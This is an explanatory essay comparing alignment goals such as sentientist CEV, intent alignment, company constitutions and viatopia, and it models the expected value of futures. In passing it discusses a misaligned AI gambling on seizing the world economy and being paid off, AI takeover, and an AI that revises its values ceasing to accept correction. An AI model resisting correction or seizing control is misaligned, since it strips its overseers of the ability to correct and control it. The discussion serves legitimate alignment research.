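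A proposal called Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition would give every sentient being a direct say. The argument for it starts from an analogy with a version of CEV that extrapolated only men's volition and relied on men to look after women's interests. Nobody would accept that version, even though well-informed men might protect those interests. Humans have treated animals far worse than men have treated women, so we have more reason to worry about leaving animals out. Excluding other sentient beings could lead to enormous suffering if humans spread wildlife to other planets or ran huge numbers of simulated minds. Under the sentientist version, the victims' own wish not to suffer would count against such plans as soon as the victims existed.

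Beings that don't exist yet are hard to include. If the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could do so by creating trillions of minds with very simple wishes and satisfying those. The proposal therefore counts only the beings who exist at each moment and adds new ones as they appear. It relies on existing voters to foresee that any minds they create will outvote them later.

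Sentientist CEV has other drawbacks. Nobody knows what an extrapolated squirrel would want, or whether an extrapolated predator would still want to hunt. Supporters reply that prey would object to hunting far more strongly than predators would insist on it, but under a lottery rule like PCEV's, one determined predator could still have too much influence. Including digital minds also raises the danger of the near misses that worry Tomasik. Many people would oppose giving animals a vote, and a fight over it could leave animals worse off than ordinary CEV would. For these reasons, the proposal's own defence concludes that sentientist CEV would be better if we could be sure of getting it right, but that it's unclear whether anyone should try.

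## How do weaker alignment goals compare with Coherent Extrapolated Volition?

Yudkowsky thinks the first powerful AI should have a smaller job than carrying out CEV, and most people who work on AI today are aiming at something smaller. A weaker goal is usually easier to specify, and mistakes in it may be easier to correct. But it leaves more for people to decide afterwards, so its value depends on who those people are and how well they choose.

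The table lists five weaker targets, roughly from the least ambitious to the most.

| Target | What the AI does | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| One limited task | Removes an immediate danger, for example by stopping reckless AI projects | Whoever controls the AI, and anyone they share power with |
| Intent alignment | Tries to do what its operator wants | Each operator |
| A company-written character | Helps users, with limits and dispositions that the company has chosen | The company, then its users |
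| People's present values | Gives people the kind of world they want now | Everyone alive, as they are today |
| Viatopia | Helps society stay in a condition to choose well | The same people after more thought, or later generations |

### Buying time and following orders

An AI limited to one task produces little value by itself. The outcome depends on how people use the extra time it gives them, and Cederborg and Chi doubt that people would have enough. The task, stopping every dangerous AI project in the world, also takes enormous power, and the people who hold that power may not want to give it up. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, MacAskill said it was "not an insane view" that a very small group should guide the world through a dangerous period. He opposes the idea because he thinks such a group would probably have the wrong moral views and would be unlikely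 to improve them with nobody to challenge it.

Intent alignment makes an AI useful for almost anything, including harm. MacAskill compares a wholly obedient AI to a hammer, which a person can use to hit a nail or somebody's head. Commercial training tends to produce an AI close to this kind, because companies can easily collect examples of good poems and working programs but can't collect examples of a just society in the same way.

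An AI that obeys perfectly can still do harm. For example, a company that pollutes rivers would use it to pollute them more cheaply. But people who dislike the results can give it different orders. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill calls an AI corrigible if it accepts human correction, and uses "control" for arrangements that stop an AI from doing harm even if it tries. He supports work on both because they make a takeover less likely and give people time to improve the AI's values.

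### A character written by a company

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to behave. MacAskill told Wiblin that choosing an AI's character is a bit like choosing a personality for the whole world's workforce, including the advisers of heads of state and the systems that run armies. A handful of companies are making that choice. He said writing a superintelligence's constitution would be "like writing instructions to god".

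MacAskill wants something between an AI that is purely a tool, like a hammer, and one with goals entirely its own. Models already refuse to help people make smallpox. He would also give them "prosocial drives" and a broad, uncontroversial idea of a good outcome, but not a particular moral theory. If someone asked for help with a selfish plan, the AI might ask how the plan would affect other people. Wiblin replied that this gives many people the creeps, and that he might not want to use a model whose makers had very different values from his own.

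Giving an AI a good character could help whether or not people stay in charge. If they do, they will rely heavily on AI advice, and principled AI advisers could help them decide better, just as a president with principled advisers usually decides better than one surrounded by yes-men. If an AI takes over, one that cares somewhat about humans might leave them a flourishing society on Earth, and might use the rest of the universe for something better than a worthless goal such as making paperclips.

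MacAskill would ideally give AIs a good way of thinking about morality instead of a fixed set of answers. He thinks this leaves more room for error, because an AI with a slightly faulty method might notice its mistakes, while an AI with slightly faulty values would want to keep those values. But he doubts that companies will do this, because they want predictable, uncontroversial models. An AI that revises its own morality might also stop accepting correction.

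Written rules are more predictable, but they can be hard to apply. Almost every action has some tiny chance of causing a death, so an AI that strictly followed the rule "never kill people" could do almost nothing. Its makers could permit risks below one in a million, but the AI would still need a way to choose when every option was riskier than that. It should prefer endangering a thousand people to endangering everyone, and the rule provides no basis for that preference. Philosophers have proposed various ways to combine absolute prohibitions with uncertainty, but none is generally accepted.

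A company could also train an AI to dislike risk, which would make its other values matter less. MacAskill imagines a misaligned AI with a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If every extra dollar matters equally to the AI, it will turn down any guaranteed offer below $500 trillion. But suppose its satisfaction from x dollars is x ÷ (x + 1 million), which never rises above 1. A guaranteed $1 million then satisfies it as much as the gamble does, and people could easily afford that. The AI would still have to believe the offer. It couldn't sue anyone who broke the promise, and it might suspect that the situation was a test.

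### Giving people what they want now

An AI could take people's values as they are. It wouldn't have to predict what anyone would think after a thousand years of reflection, but it would still have to combine the wishes of billions of people who disagree, which caused much of the trouble with CEV.

It might also make today's moral mistakes permanent, which is why Yudkowsky wouldn't have wanted the ancient Greeks to build one. Forethought notes that people with different outlooks think the world is in the middle of a moral catastrophe. Some point to the tens of billions of animals in factory farms, others to the more than 70 million abortions each year, and others to extreme inequality or the loss of religious faith. If any of them is right, an AI that served the prevailing values could preserve the catastrophe.

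Our present values may also have little to do with the choices a superintelligence would face. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines memoirs written by humans whom ants have aligned. The humans want to follow their instructions, but the instructions themselves cause trouble.

| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never study disease, and colonies die from one |
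| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them next to colonies |
| Study whatever they like, but act only as before | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
| Give the ants information, and nothing else | They can point out food but can't explain infection |
| Take only actions that ants can recognise | They lead infected ants away but can't use a fungicide |
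| Anything that leaves ant hills unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, who can never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council decides, after much controversy, that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light |

The first row resembles an AI with a limited task, and the last resembles CEV. Conitzer isn't sure that the question in the last row has an answer, since ants that understood physics would no longer be much like ants. If the council gave up on that question and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

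Humans might not be in the ants' position, because we have language and an AI could help us understand our options. Conitzer thinks some ideas may still be permanently beyond us, and mentions that after a century nobody has a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics. But physicists still make very accurate predictions with it, so people may be able to choose sensibly among options they only partly understand. Conitzer also concedes that some of the outcomes in the table might be acceptable. The ants whose hills are sacred lose the chance to settle other planets, but they are very well protected.

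### Why a pleasant future may be worth little

Suppose an AI that served our present values brought peace, health and enough wealth for people to live more or less as they liked. In their *Better Futures* series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that this might achieve only a small fraction of what matters, though many people would say it achieves most of it.

Forethought lists choices that such a society could get wrong without its citizens noticing. It might own billions of digital minds that ought to be free. It might have far too few people, or far too many with lives that are only just worth living. It might devote itself to friendship and scholarship, which would waste resources that could have supported blissful minds if only experiences matter, or it might fill itself with blissful minds, which would be a waste if friendship and knowledge matter for their own sake. The society might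 also ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban recreational drugs, or let whoever reaches a galaxy first keep it. On many of these questions, Forethought sees no safe option that would satisfy most reasonable moral views.

Some uses of resources may also be far better than others. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect he exaggerated, but they cite a survey in which more than half of people rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the best experiences stand out that much, a civilisation could use every galaxy quite well and still miss most of the possible value.

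They illustrate the problem with a simple model, in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03.

Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and one in a thousand scores above about 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best feasible score, the average future achieves about 6.5% of it.

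MacAskill's estimate is close to that, though he didn't derive it from the model. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. He later moved closer to 10% and then settled on 5–10%, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025).

These figures affect what people should work on. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and a surviving future is worth 0.1. Removing all the risk would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of a surviving future from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk. But MacAskill suspects that improving good futures is harder than preventing catastrophes, so he claims only that the two have roughly similar priority.

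In a comment on MacAskill and finm's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of part of the series, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that if value depends on a great many fragile factors, fixing one still leaves the others wrong. The future might improve from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth, which is hardly worth having. He thinks far more is at stake in worlds where wealth, bargaining and better reasoning reliably lead people to the right answers unless a disaster such as a permanent dictatorship prevents it.

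MacAskill agreed that this would be true with a hundred factors, but said it might not be true with five. Moorhouse added that the future can improve a lot if the factors rise and fall together. If all five factors in the model always had the same value, the average future would score 1/6 instead of 1/32, even though no factor had improved on average. Protecting a society that tends to get everything right might have that effect.

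Readers can also reject the low scores. As with the common-sense utopia, most of us would choose a guaranteed pleasant future over a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction, which implies that the pleasant future scores above 0.1. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that this intuition is mistaken, but someone who trusts it more than their arguments could reasonably give the pleasant future a high score.

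### How far would reflection bring people together?

We would lose very little by choosing weaker targets if most decent people, given enough time, ended up wanting the same things. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and then doing it. They disagree, and consider several reasons for optimism.

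People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable. But these help with almost any aim, so once everyone has plenty of them, people may disagree about which aims to pursue. Scott Alexander compares this to train lines that share a route before diverging.

Moral views have also improved, at least by our own standards. Yet slaves and women could protest and organise, unlike chickens or people who never come into existence. Companies could also design digital servants that never complain.

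Barnett doubts that greater wealth would make people more generous, and his doubts seem justified so far. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their $16 trillion, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income.

AI advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, but people might not take the advice. For example, even if you suspected that after many years of moral reflection you would spend money on strangers rather than on a birthday present for your partner, you would probably still buy the present.

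The deeper argument against convergence depends on whether there are objective moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them, but they could seem alien to us. Conitzer asks whether we would accept letting humanity slowly die out and filling the universe with a particular kind of lizard if that turned out to be right. If there are no moral facts, different people won't necessarily reach the same conclusions on reflection. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure might disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best.

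MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people would converge on the right view and act on it. They also doubt the common idea that humans would converge with each other but not with AIs or aliens. In their view, either something about the world leads very different minds to the same values, or humans will probably disagree among themselves too. That weakens one argument for preferring human control to AI control. Still, humans have much in common, including the ability to feel pleasure and pain, and might agree on enough to avoid the worst outcomes without agreeing on the best one.

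### Trading instead of agreeing

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade because, as Greenblatt argued, different groups often want different things. People who want only a comfortable, free society could keep the whole Milky Way and let a small group of total utilitarians have the rest, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Tomasik made the related argument that people who want to reduce suffering could gain from compromise, because fighting for complete control risks losing everything.

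Trade works less well between groups that all want as many resources as possible. Suppose one such group holds the right moral view and has 1% of the world's power. Other groups that want every galaxy for something else have 9%, and people who are content with the Milky Way have the remaining 90%. If the groups that want the other galaxies divide them in proportion to their power, the group with the right view gets 10% of them. Trade has raised its share from 1% to 10%, but 90% of the value is still lost. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar rough guess that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, such people might make up about ten in N of those who want unlimited resources.

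Similar values don't necessarily make trade easier. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no act of worship can honour both gods. But sometimes one thing can satisfy two views. For example, someone who values only bliss and someone who values only wisdom might agree to create minds that have both.

Extortion of the kind Sotala and Gloor describe could cancel the gains. On views that give extra weight to bad things, even a small share of resources spent carrying out threats could wipe out most of the future's value. A majority could also ban what a minority most wants. If only a few people hold power, the right view may not be represented.

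*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* questions how often trade would matter, since it helps only in the rather specific case where some people, but not all, hold the right moral view and also have significant power. That seems accurate, but these conditions needn't be rare. MacAskill and Moorhouse count minorities as small as one in a million, and it would be more surprising if everyone or no one held the right view.

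### Viatopia

If nobody knows what the best future is, people could aim for a society that is likely to find it. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill calls this viatopia and defines it as an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, meaning that its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. If the best feasible future is worth 1, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 0.9, and otherwise one worth 0, would qualify with an expected value of 0.54. On MacAskill's illustrative figures, our own society has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so viatopia's would be at least six times as high.

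He compares it to a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but knows a good education will help. A viatopia would have plenty of wealth and knowledge and very little risk of catastrophe. People could trade and avoid war, and would want to examine their own values. Good arguments would tend to win, and no group could easily overturn the arrangement. One version is the "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and then debates what to do with the future.

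Like CEV, viatopia puts off the biggest decisions until people know more. But under CEV, an AI predicts the outcome of humanity's reflection, and nobody can check the prediction before the AI acts. In viatopia, people reflect for themselves, with AI as an adviser, and can change course.

MacAskill has suggested that countries could delay claims on resources in space and make new institutions expire unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The countries that built Intelsat, the first global satellite network, signed an interim agreement and began negotiating a permanent one five years later.

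The idea has obvious weak points. One reader objected that "we" have never managed to hold such a discussion, and that expecting a useful consensus is utopian. Another asked why society should ever stop being a viatopia. Any grand vision it settled on might be narrow and mistaken, so perhaps it should always keep its options open. But society can't put off some choices forever. For example, distant galaxies will produce nothing if nobody ever decides what to use them for.

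A reader of *Better Futures* objected on more practical grounds that if people will probably miss the ideal future anyway, they might do better to improve the world step by step, which brings benefits along the way. MacAskill sees much merit in solving urgent problems one at a time, but he thinks this approach gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. Someone choosing between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to allow wiser decisions needs some idea of where society should be heading.

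### Comparing the targets by expected value

We can compare an ambitious target with a modest one using invented numbers. Suppose an attempt at something like CEV has a 20% chance of producing a future worth 1, and otherwise produces a near miss worth −0.2. Its expected value is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0.04.

A modest target might succeed 60% of the time, producing a future worth only 0.3, and otherwise yield 0. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, more than four times as much.

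The modest future might also lead on to the ambitious one. If it does so with probability c, the modest target is worth

0.6 × [(1 − c) × 0.3 + c × 1] = 0.18 + 0.42c.

If c is 25%, that comes to 0.285, and an immediate attempt at the ambitious target would need about a 40% chance of success to match it.

| Assumptions | Ambitious target | Modest target |
|---|---|---|
| As above, with c at zero | 0.04 | 0.18 |
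| c is 25% | 0.04 | 0.285 |
| Ambitious failures are worth 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Modest success is worth 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Modest success is worth 0.05, and c is 2% | 0.04 | 0.041 |

In the third row, the ambitious target is slightly better because failure no longer does any harm. The case for the modest target therefore depends on how bad near misses are and on how much a merely pleasant future is worth. With c at zero, the modest target is better only if its success is worth more than 0.067, which is within MacAskill's range of 5–10% for a surviving future. In the last row, a 2% chance of moving on to something better is enough to put the modest target ahead again.

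The formula assumes that people in the modest future can move on without risk. If they have to gamble, and failure is still worth −0.2, they should wait until the ambitious attempt has at least a 42% chance of success, because below that they would do better to keep the 0.3 they already have. If they waited until the chance was 80%, the attempt would be worth 0.76, and the modest target would be worth 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46 from the start. A modest target that locks in today's values loses this advantage, while viatopia would be designed to keep it.

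### Does the chance of utopia matter more than the chance of doom?

Some total utilitarians on the Effective Altruism Forum have argued for ambitious alignment goals, saying that modest futures are worth almost nothing. One described a "mediocre" future in which a superintelligence with ordinary human values settles the reachable galaxies with ten billion happy people around each star. An AI that used every joule of energy to create good experiences would produce at least 10¹⁵ times as much wellbeing. Bostrom's figures for a single star imply the same ratio.

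If utopia is worth 1, the mediocre future is worth 10⁻¹⁵. Turning a 50% risk of doom into a guaranteed mediocre future would then add only 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ to the expected value. Raising the chance of utopia by one in a trillion would add 2,000 times as much.

Other readers thought this made the mediocre future artificially bad, because a civilisation with superintelligence should be able to support far more than ten billion people per star. They also objected that a utilitarian who works only on giving AI utilitarian values, and leaves preventing extinction to everyone else, is taking advantage of other people's cooperation. If every religious and political group did the same for its own values, humanity might well go extinct.

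One reader suggested a compromise in which an AI could use half the reachable universe for utilitarian aims and most of the other half for someone else's aims, and leave a few planets for people who want ordinary human lives. If a purely utilitarian future is worth 1 to a utilitarian, this one would be worth about 0.5, and developers would be much more likely to build it because it would suit more people. A 10% chance of the compromise is worth 0.05, while a 1% chance of the purely utilitarian future is worth 0.01. The person who made the original argument agreed, and concluded that what matters is how much weight utilitarian values get in the AI's goals.

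Another participant doubted that a superintelligence would keep dividing its resources in this way. It might resolve its moral uncertainty in favour of a single view and devote all its resources to it. A group that had accepted a tenth of the weight could then end up with all of the universe or none of it.
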